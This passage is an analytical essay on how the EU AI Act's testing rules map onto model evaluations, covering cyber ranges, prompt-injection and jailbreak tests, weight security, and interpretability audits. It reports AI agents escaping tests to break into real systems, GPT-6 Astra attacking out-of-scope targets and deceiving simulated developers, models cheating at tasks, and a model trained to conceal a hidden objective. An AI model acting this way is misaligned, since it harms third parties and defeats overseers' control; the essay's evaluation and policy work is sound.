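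DIGITALEUROPE (2023), an industry association, supported limiting the rules on foundation models to transparency requirements. It warned that a company with 50 employees could face compliance costs of well over €300,000 for a single product that uses AI. The association saw this estimate as a reason to lighten the law, but it could equally support the small-business case for moving duties to the model's developer, because it is an estimate of what a small firm would pay when the law regulates products.

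Google's October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, puts the same idea in terms of product safety. Google argued that the Act should regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, because safety, quality and the effect on fundamental rights depend on how a model is used in a specific application. It pointed out that a weaker model can be more dangerous than a stronger one if someone uses it in a sensitive field, and that a system with few users can do a lot of harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors.

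The fullest argument that context matters came after the negotiations, in *AI safety is not a model property* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) of Princeton University. They start with phishing, where an attacker sends an email to lure someone to a malicious web page or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models can write such emails persuasively. But the email may be an ordinary message about a project deadline with a link. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the attacker does not have to show it to the model. To prevent the model from writing phishing emails, the developer would have to make it refuse to write emails at all, including honest marketing.

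The argument is that whether an output does harm depends on facts about its use, and the user decides which of these facts to give the model. A malicious user can leave out the incriminating ones, so that the harmful request looks the same as a harmless one. Safety training cannot recover the missing information, so the developer can only refuse both requests or allow both.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem elsewhere. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could not help with a weapon would have to refuse help with any bioengineering. Someone who wants to mislead the public about vaccines could ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add misleading context afterwards. They cite research finding that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A student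 can also ask for help with homework without saying that it is homework.

They limit the claim mainly to misuse, though they think it also applies, less strongly, to bias, accidents and hostile inputs in many cases. They support training the model to refuse when content is harmful regardless of what anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally made the same exception for intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model can't determine whether someone consented. Many developers nevertheless block all intimate images, because this hinders legitimate users far less than blocking all emails would. So the argument depends partly on how much useful activity a developer would have to block.

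Narayanan and Kapoor want defences placed where attacks arrive, instead of relying on the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses protect people from phishing regardless of who or what wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also watch for abuse by reviewing an account's whole history, perhaps hundreds of requests, which gives it far more information than a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that developers had published little evidence of how well such monitoring worked.

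They still want red teaming, but they think it should find out what attackers can newly do with the best models, so that defenders get an early warning. They argue that asking whether someone can misuse a model is no use, because the answer is always yes. A red team might instead build a program that gathers information about a target, writes a phishing email, takes over an account and hides the traces, and see how much of this a model can automate.

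Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead this work because a developer has a reason not to do it well. If a test shows that a model gives a dangerous answer, the developer can train the answer away and avoid bad publicity. If a test shows that the model can help with hacking through innocent-looking steps, the developer can't fix it that way and must admit that it is knowingly releasing a tool for attackers, so it would rather not find out. Outsiders can also be biased. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a small number of effective altruism organisations had funded much of the early work on biological risks from language models.

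All this undermines tests of refusals much more than tests of ability. If a red team finds that a model declines every openly criminal request, that is little evidence of how it would respond to an attacker who divides the job into innocent pieces. Testing whether the model can carry out those pieces does not require it to guess anyone's intentions. Such a test can support the Future of Life Institute's demand that someone verify a model's capabilities, even if it cannot show that the model is safe. The argument is also weaker where nobody is trying to deceive the model. No criminal had hidden his purpose from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when they attacked other companies during test runs.

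In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's title was too sweeping. He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that deciding which takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions themselves, so the dispute is mostly about how many there are.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) considers giving the model the context it lacks. With access to a user's messages and files, the model could better judge that person's intentions. But this would break the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets no more access than its task requires, and it would create new ways to steal personal data. The paper also gives some credit to training in the model, which has reduced harmful and biased outputs and made attacks harder for casual attackers. It approves of regulators concentrating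 on use over development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI has emergent dangers that even its developers do not foresee, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They put voluntary evaluations before release low on this scale and say that, done well, these could give defenders time to prepare. They fear that governments will move on to requiring licenses for models, although freely downloadable models are only months behind the best.

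By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, Article 55 is a moderate case. It is precautionary and burdens developers for harm that attackers might do, but the EU adopted it through normal legislation, and no official has to approve a release. They say both sides of their debate with Thompson can accept auditing, though they do not say whether they would make it compulsory before release.

### Testing the model, but on the developer's terms

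Besides its argument about use, Google objected to a law that would prescribe the testing method and require outsiders to test every model in the class. It accepted that foundation models benefit from risk assessment, which could include internal red teaming, and it welcomed red teaming as a way to test its own systems.

Google's objection to outside testers was partly practical. In 2023 the industry had no settled standards for how much access testers should get, which weaknesses they should look for, or how they should disclose what they found. Google also doubted that there were enough qualified people, and the same few experts might test several competitors and learn secrets from each. Giving anyone access to an unreleased model is sensitive, and publishing its weaknesses could help attackers.

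Google proposed that providers should have an approach to red teaming and disclose their methods and procedures, but should not have to share the results. A customer could then learn that a company had spent a month looking for ways to misuse its model, but not whether it had found any. Some results could help attackers, which is a good reason to keep them from the public but a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that can keep them secure. The concern about trade secrets might remain.

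Google also criticised the use of computing power to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Two models trained with the same amount of computation would count as equally risky, even if only one developer cleaned its data, checked for bias and tested its model continuously. Better training methods can also produce a strong model with less computation, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one. Google rejected the number of users as a measure as well, because nobody knows it until after release.

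Google preferred to classify models by their performance in tests, and compared these to car crash tests, which measure the result instead of the details of production. But a crash test takes place before anyone knows who will drive the car, or where. Google's preference therefore assumes that testing a model by itself can show something about its risk, although the same paper says that safety depends on the specific use.

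The two can be reconciled. A model test might measure one contribution to the risk, just as a crash test can show that a car protects its passengers without showing that a particular driver will be careful. Google came close to saying this when it distinguished a model's capabilities from its effect on fundamental rights. But it also called benchmarks the closest approximation of risk, partly because they take account of a model's safety features. That reason holds only while the features work. Airbags are hard to remove from every car of one make, but Google acknowledged that some ways of releasing a model let users remove its safety filters.

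The comparison is also hard to reconcile with letting each developer choose its own method. Car buyers can compare crash-test results because different makes go through the same test. Google recognised that common benchmarks did not yet exist and wanted experts, providers and regulators to develop them together, through a code of practice for the most advanced models. But it considered mandatory testing of products before launch disproportionate, so a product could have been released without being tested.

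*Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the industry statement that called Spain's red-teaming process unclear, offered a compromise. The European AI Forum, an association of European AI organisations, issued the paper on 24 October with the developers Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. The signatories shared Google's doubts about computing power as a measure and feared higher costs and slower releases, but they accepted much more compulsory testing than Google did.

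Under their plan, every provider would red-team its models internally, using an approach that the AI Office would develop with interested parties. Providers would also document the model, its risks, its training and any evaluations. If a provider published its model, the documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use, subject to protection for business secrets, it would have no further obligations. A provider that kept its model closed would have to let vetted outsiders red-team it regularly before release and send the results to the AI Office. It would also need a system for reducing risks, and independent auditors would check it after release.

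The Forum thus treated publication as a substitute for outside testing, on the grounds that people cannot assess risks in a model they cannot examine. Publication does let many more people examine a model, but it doesn't ensure that anyone competent will. Outsiders can also start only after release, so if they find a serious danger, the developer can no longer recall the copies. The final Act makes no such exception for the most capable models.

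### Where the views part

The three views disagree least about whether testers can measure a model's usefulness to attackers, which is one part of cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute wants to verify capabilities, Google wanted benchmarks to identify "materially new capabilities", and Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to build realistic attacks. All three assume that a tester can learn something from the model before knowing every application. Resistance to hostile inputs is harder to assign to a tester, because it depends on both the model and the system that uses it.

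The parties used similar words about interpretability but asked for very different things. The three governments' model cards would contain the information needed "to understand the functioning of the model", and their first example was the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. That number doesn't help anyone work out why the bank's model discouraged a customer. *A law for foundation models* went further and argued that a provider should not sell a model without knowing its basic processes. Neither the governments nor the paper said how a tester would establish that a provider knows enough. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think safety depends little on the model itself, say that being able to examine its internals gives an advantage to people trying to detect deception, but that the value of this depends partly on investment in interpretability.

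Both sides also appeal to unpredictability. Thompson cites developers' surprise at their own models as a reason for strong regulation. Google argued against writing the tools for predicting and measuring capabilities into law because rapid change would soon make them out of date. These positions are compatible if a law requires forecasts without specifying the technique, but they conflict if nobody can forecast well enough for the result to affect a decision about release.

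Bad test results may carry over from models to systems more reliably than good ones. If a model invents facts about overdraft fees, a bank's chatbot built on it will probably do so too unless the bank intervenes. But even if the model gets the fees right, the chatbot may still reveal one customer's balance to another because of careless permissions. The Institute's argument about a shared flaw depends only on bad results carrying over, while a regulator that treated a good score as evidence of a safe product would be relying on good results carrying over. Similarly, Narayanan says in slides for *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating a model does not tell people whether products made from it are useful.

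Whether a group supports outside testers does not depend on whether it wants to test models or their uses. The Institute distrusts self-assessment, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust a developer's motives for finding problems that it cannot fix. Outside testers are worthwhile only if they find something that internal teams miss or would rather not report. Google objects that outside testing could expose secrets, would take up scarce experts and would require access to unreleased models. The Forum would accept these drawbacks only for closed models. To choose between these positions, a lawmaker has to know what outside testers have added in practice and how much access they needed.

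People who agree that tests are informative can also disagree about whether to make them compulsory. The Institute expected companies to ignore rules that carried no penalties. The three governments would have considered sanctions only after an observation period in which developers repeatedly breached the transparency rules and failed to correct themselves. An AI governance body could have checked how developers applied the model cards, and companies could have reported breaches they noticed. This would work for a missing model card, which any customer can notice, but customers cannot tell whether a developer left out a difficult test or stopped testing when the results became awkward.

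## Cybersecurity testing

Cybersecurity testing involves three separate questions: how much a model helps attackers, how well it resists hostile input, and how well its developer protects the weights. A good result on one is little evidence about the others. For example, a model that is useless to attackers can still be easy to trick, and a developer can protect the weights of a model that gives its customers dangerous help.

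| Question | Typical test | Object of the test | Main provision in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the model help an attacker? | Hacking tasks, with safeguards off | The model, run in a harness | Article 55, as a systemic risk |
| How well does it resist hostile input? | Red teams attack it and count their successes | The model, and each system built on it | Article 55 for the model, Article 15 for high-risk systems |
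| How well does the company protect the weights? | Inspections and staged break-ins | The company | Article 55 |

### Article 15 and Article 55

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that assesses bank customers' creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Robustness here means coping with errors and faults, and cybersecurity means resisting attacks on the system, such as data poisoning and hostile input. The article does not address whether the system could help someone attack a third party.

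Article 55 covers that question under the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and theft under the duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. It also requires adversarial testing of the model, but does not specify what testers should try to make the model do.

Together, the two articles still don't cover everything. The bank's customer service chatbot from the earlier example would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to it, although banks have to follow other rules on computer security. Article 55 requires the model's provider to test the model, but the provider can't test the permissions the bank gives its chatbot.

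Where both articles apply, the firm building the system depends on its supplier. Under Article 15, the firm should guard, where appropriate, against tampering with components trained by others. It can look for odd behaviour, but it cannot search the supplier's training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, studied data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. AISI says the work suggests that such attacks may be easier than previously believed. This supports the claim that only tests by the model's developer can fill certain gaps.

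### How much a model helps an attacker

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a weakness in a target and retrieve a hidden string of characters. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

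AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, and uses this to track the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The next models did so well that the tests could barely measure their limits, since passing every task establishes only a minimum level of ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, even though AISI deliberately limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

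Capture-the-flag tasks also test skills one at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine them. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses arranged so that each success opens the way to the next. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company in 32 steps. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. A test on the range works like this:

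1. The testers start the agent inside the network, as if an attacker had already gained entry. They give it standard security tools and a goal, which is to extract sensitive data from a protected database.
2. The agent works without human help. It explores the network, exploits a weakness, steals login details, moves to other machines, analyses unfamiliar software and secures continued access for itself.
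3. The testers record how far it gets. The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, so an agent that never reaches the database still gets credit for its progress.
4. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal or exhausts its budget, which can be as much as 100 million tokens. The testers then start again with a fresh copy of the network.
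5. Staff read the transcripts to check that the agent did not inflate its result by cheating, as AISI says it does for all the capability results it publishes.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both versions had the same name, so a law that requires a test before release must also specify which version the developer has to test.

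### What ten runs can establish

Suppose a model has a fixed chance of finishing the range on each run, and the runs are independent. Three successes in ten runs are most likely if that chance is 30%, but much lower or higher chances could easily produce the same result.

When a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% interval excludes true success rates that would make that result very unlikely. At a true rate of 6.7%, the probabilities of zero, one and two successes would be about 50%, 36% and 11.5%, leaving 2.5% for three or more. This makes 6.7% the lower end of the interval. The upper end is about 65%, where the probability of three or fewer successes would also be 2.5%. Three successes in ten are therefore compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65%. The same calculation for six successes in ten gives about 26 to 88%.

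The intervals overlap so much that these scores alone do not show that the newer version was better. Together, the two versions succeeded in nine of 20 runs. If they were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of those nine successes by luck about 18% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is also useful evidence, because the earlier version could not finish that range. Testers would need about 40 runs of each model to reliably distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

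Small differences between models' scores mean little when a test has only ten attempts, because one extra success raises the score by ten percentage points. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 2 out of 10 on The Last Ones, while AISI's report in May gives it 3 out of 10.

Three successes in ten runs prove that the model can finish this range, and an attacker who can retry for free may not care whether the chance of success is 10% or 50%. Ten failures would be less conclusive, since a model with a 30% chance of success would fail all ten runs almost 3% of the time.

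The intervals account for random variation between runs, but not for differences between the test range and a real network. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Performance was still improving at a budget of 100 million tokens, so the limit of the model's ability was probably higher than the test showed.

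### Harder targets

AISI's next ranges had stronger security controls. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for one with no planted route to the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 74 to 100% for the success rate, much narrower than the interval for three successes in ten.

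Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and AISI had turned off an important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. On the other hand, AISI thought that a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results.

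Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that this does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Some testers use real software instead of simulated networks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested models on real products without planting any weaknesses in them. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol at the three lower levels of difficulty and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. It still failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any at the top level. These results are weaker than the perfect score on Zero Energy, which suggests that performance depends heavily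 on the target.

Models may also have seen the answers to public benchmarks in their training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, but the company worried about such contamination and built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

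OpenAI classified Astra as "Critical" under its own risk framework because, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September 2026, with additional safeguards. A capability test can therefore determine which protections a developer uses without stopping the release.

### Attacks that nobody requested

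All these tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. Before Astra's release, AISI also tested whether the model would attack targets outside its instructions. It gave the model security tasks in a simulation and switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. Astra deceived only simulated developers, and no real systems were involved.

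Unclear instructions may explain some of this. Astra often asked for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. But even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the simulation, Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

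OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models very hard hacking problems and placed a honeypot, or decoy, in the surrounding test equipment. A model could attack the decoy instead of solving the problem. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. Both models ran without cyber safeguards in this test too, so filters do not explain the difference from AISI's result.

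In OpenAI's test, Astra could take a shortcut on a puzzle by using the equipment around it, while AISI's simulations gave it a broader environment that included developers it could deceive. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on this honeypot, but it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to recognise some forbidden shortcuts better than others, though neither test establishes this. Six days after release, OpenAI added that the zero was only limited evidence about other tasks. If a law let the developer choose a single test of this kind, the choice could decide whether the model looked better or worse than its predecessor.

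AISI's result shows that Astra without filters will sometimes launch an attack that nobody requested, but not how often the released product would. OpenAI designed its standard filters to block such behaviour, and it also monitors Astra whenever customers use it with tools. Testers would have to repeat the simulations with these protections switched on to find out how well they work together. Even those results might not match real use, because AISI warns that the model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. The real rate could be higher or lower than the 29.2% AISI measured, and a customer could not calculate it from the test.

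### Resistance to hostile input

Hostile input can come from the user or from somebody else. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. A bank whose AI agent reads customers' emails has to worry about prompt injection even if all its staff are honest.

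Gray Swan, a company that builds prompt injection tests, tried 1,810 attacks on Astra with safeguards on. The attacks were meant to make the model do things such as steal or destroy data or move money without permission. Attackers given 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A success rate means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts the attacker had. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed about 45% of the time. This estimate is rough because some tasks may resist every attempt and real attackers learn from their failures.

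Astra did better in OpenAI's internal test, resisting 99.79% of prompt injections, up from 96.23%. This rate is for single attacks, so the 0.21% failure rate is more comparable to the rough 0.6% above than to the 8.5%. OpenAI also used an automated attacker from the same programme to train Astra, which gave the model some practice against that style of attack. The outside attacks are therefore a better guide to how Astra will handle unfamiliar attackers.

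OpenAI tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks without the filters that protect the released product. It reports high refusal rates for attacks prepared in advance. Half of these attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which is a sensible way to check whether the model had learned to resist only the attackers it was trained against. OpenAI also used attackers that adapt over a conversation, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt.

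Filters can fail. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had developed an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works for many different requests. A developer that tests only against known attacks would miss new ones like these.

A US test shows why the finished product also needs testing. In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

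CAISI at first believed that other protections in the product made the vulnerabilities harmless. It then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack on the model, which worked about half the time. A test of the model alone would not have found the flaws in the surrounding software, and an ordinary software audit might have dismissed them. The developer could test this combination because it had built both parts. Only the bank can give testers the complete system for its chatbot.

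### Protecting the weights

Testers have to examine the company to find out whether someone could steal the weights. They can check who has permission to copy the weights and whether staff follow the rules, and they can hire a red team to attempt a theft. A useful result would include how far the red team got, what help it had from insiders, and how long the company took to notice.

Companies publish more about their protections than about such results. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models, along with isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. These measures are sensible and close to what the Code of Practice requires, but describing them does not show that they would keep out a skilled team.

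Tests of a model's hacking ability help to decide how well its weights should be protected from theft. A thief who copied Astra's weights would not get the filters and monitoring that OpenAI runs on its own servers. AISI's results with the cyber filters off are therefore a better guide to what a stolen copy could do than any test of the public product. This is a good reason to test models without safeguards even if the developer never intends to sell them that way.

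Freely downloadable models limit how long this protection matters. AISI found in 2026 that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. On these figures, guarding a closed model's weights delays the spread of its abilities by months, which defenders can use to repair their systems. But AISI cautions that the comparison does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

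### When tests cause harm

In 2026, several tests of hacking ability affected organisations that had not agreed to take part. In July, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards hindered the work, so it turned to a downloadable Chinese model.

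Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The cause was a configuration error that had left another company's test environment connected to the open internet. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files. Help Net Security lists the break-in among incidents during testing.

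AISI also had an accident. It explains that it ran seven models on two ranges between 25 and 28 July, 122 times in total. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack and contacted the maintainer of a real open-source project. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, all the attempts failed and AISI knew of no harm. A second testing organisation disclosed further incidents on the same day in August. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) says that some of the attempts reported that day had succeeded.

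AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet, as OpenAI notes in its own account. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. It had also disabled the cyber filters, which is necessary for testing underlying ability.

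Clearer instructions would help, but they do not replace containment. In July, AISI reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber tests, by doing something explicitly forbidden or outside the scope of the task. Sol tried in 12.6% of tests. Cheating may spoil a result in a sealed simulation, but it can harm other people if the simulation is connected to the internet.

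A law that requires strong elicitation with safeguards off requires developers to run models in a particularly dangerous form. It should therefore also set conditions for the test environment:

- The environment must hold even if the model tries to leave. AISI drew this conclusion after its accident and is redesigning its tests accordingly, according to SecurityBrief UK.
- Someone other than the person who built the environment should check it before the first run, and again after any change. AISI has published a benchmark for whether agents can escape from test environments, so testers can partly automate this.
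- Internet access should be off unless the test needs it. If it is on, the tester should restrict it and monitor the run live, with the power to stop it.
- The developer, the tester and any company hosting the environment must agree in advance who is responsible for containment.
- The tester must promptly tell any outsiders whom the model has reached, as well as the regulator.

Zero Energy shows the value of the third condition. AISI made a configuration error there too, months after its accident. The error gave the models a better starting position and made the results harder to interpret, but it did not expose anyone outside the test because internet access was off.

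Containment makes tests less realistic. An agent that cannot download a tool may fail where an attacker would succeed, and a model may detect that a network without real users is a simulation. Testers can partly compensate by supplying tools in advance and building larger simulations. They should accept the remaining loss of realism, because a more realistic test would put people at risk without their consent.

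These conditions have to bind whoever runs the tests, and they have to apply from the first dangerous test, which may take place months before release. The Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to have proper information security, but a tester can protect a developer's secrets and still let the model reach a third party's computer.

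## Interpretability testing

A tester checking for the "appropriate levels" of interpretability in Parliament's Article 28b would first have to decide what to measure. So far, "interpretability" has meant a property of a model, namely whether people can explain its behaviour from its internal workings. It can also mean a method of testing, in which people examine the model's internal activity to find faults that do not show in its answers.

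When the bank's model writes discouraging replies to customers with foreign surnames, testing whether the model is interpretable means asking whether anyone can explain why it writes them. Testers could also use interpretability methods to search the model for signs that it treats surnames differently, perhaps before any customer has complained. They could find this fault even if they could explain almost nothing else about the model.

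The 2023 texts seem to treat interpretability as a property of the model. Parliament listed it beside performance and predictability, and providers would have had to maintain it throughout the model's life, as Holistic AI's *Regulating Foundation Models and Generative AI* explains. That requirement would make little sense if interpretability meant a testing method. The Future of Life Institute also named interpretability as something to test for. The Code of Practice, by contrast, treats interpretability mainly as a method.

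### Explaining a decision without opening the model

The final Act requires explanations mainly for high-risk systems. Their providers must document each system's "general logic", and people affected by certain automated decisions can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played. Article 13 also requires systems to be transparent enough for the firms using them to interpret their output. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), even the accompanying guidance does not specify how much transparency is enough.

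A firm can produce some of these explanations without access to the model's internals. The bank could change one entry at a time in a loan application and see how the credit score changes. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) proposes scoring such techniques on faithfulness (whether the explanation matches what the model did), robustness (whether it survives small changes) and complexity, but someone would still have to set the minimum scores.

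For agents that work through many steps, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) expects compliance to depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the model's written reasoning. The bank can log all four itself. System-level testing can therefore do much to secure interpretability if the term only means that people can make sense of a system's decisions. The Institute's claim that interpretability cannot be secured at the system level is plausible only if the term refers to the model's internal workings.

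### How researchers read a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, which the next layer updates. Researchers can record these numbers, called activations, but a single number rarely has a clear meaning.

A probe is a simple classifier that tests a model's activations for one particular thing. To build a probe for false statements, researchers run the model on many statements that they have labelled true or false. They then find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for false statements and low for true ones, and calculate the same sum for new text. Probes take little compute to run, but they detect only what researchers have labelled. They can also respond to something that merely accompanies falsehood in the examples, such as an unusual subject.

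A sparse autoencoder does not need labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few components, which it picks from a large stock:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength at that moment. Training keeps almost all the strengths at zero. Researchers look at the passages where a feature is strong and give it a name, such as "AI regulation". The name is their interpretation and can be wrong. The rebuilt activations also never match the originals exactly, so some information is lost.

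Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens identifies the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word, immediately or later. The researchers calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer changes the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at every later point. They average this over a thousand prompts to separate the model's general tendencies from the effects of a particular context. The lens can then produce a ranked list of words for any moment in the model's processing. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read computer code containing a bug that nobody had pointed out, the list included "ERROR".

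A readable pattern may still have no effect on the answer. To test whether it does, researchers change the pattern, leave the rest alone and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

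Interventions also reveal what a tool misses. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it was using knowledge that the swap had not changed. Anthropic estimates that the patterns the lens reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Therefore, if no suspicious word appears on the list, that is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

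### Access to the weights

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) points out that most interpretability methods need white-box access. The paper notes that outsiders can therefore usually apply them only to open models, even though safety concerns about powerful closed models motivate much of the research.

A firm that downloads an open model can record its activations and swap one pattern for another. The bank can do neither because it only rents its model. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* argued that researchers and authorities can "look under the hood" of open models. The company releases open models and so had an interest in making this claim, but it is correct. A firm using an open model would still need specialist staff, whom few application builders employ. Only the developer of a closed model, and people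 the developer gives access to, can do this work on it.

### Searching for planted faults

Access to a model's internals is worth requiring only if it helps testers find faults. Researchers test whether it does with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another group tries to find it. The organisers know what the fault is, so they can score the second group's findings.

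In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in the automated scoring that developers use to train models, and to conceal this aim when asked. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and their techniques included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

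This is good evidence for giving testers extensive access, but weaker evidence for interpretability. The successful teams might have relied on the training data alone, and one team with restricted access is too few to show how often such teams fail.

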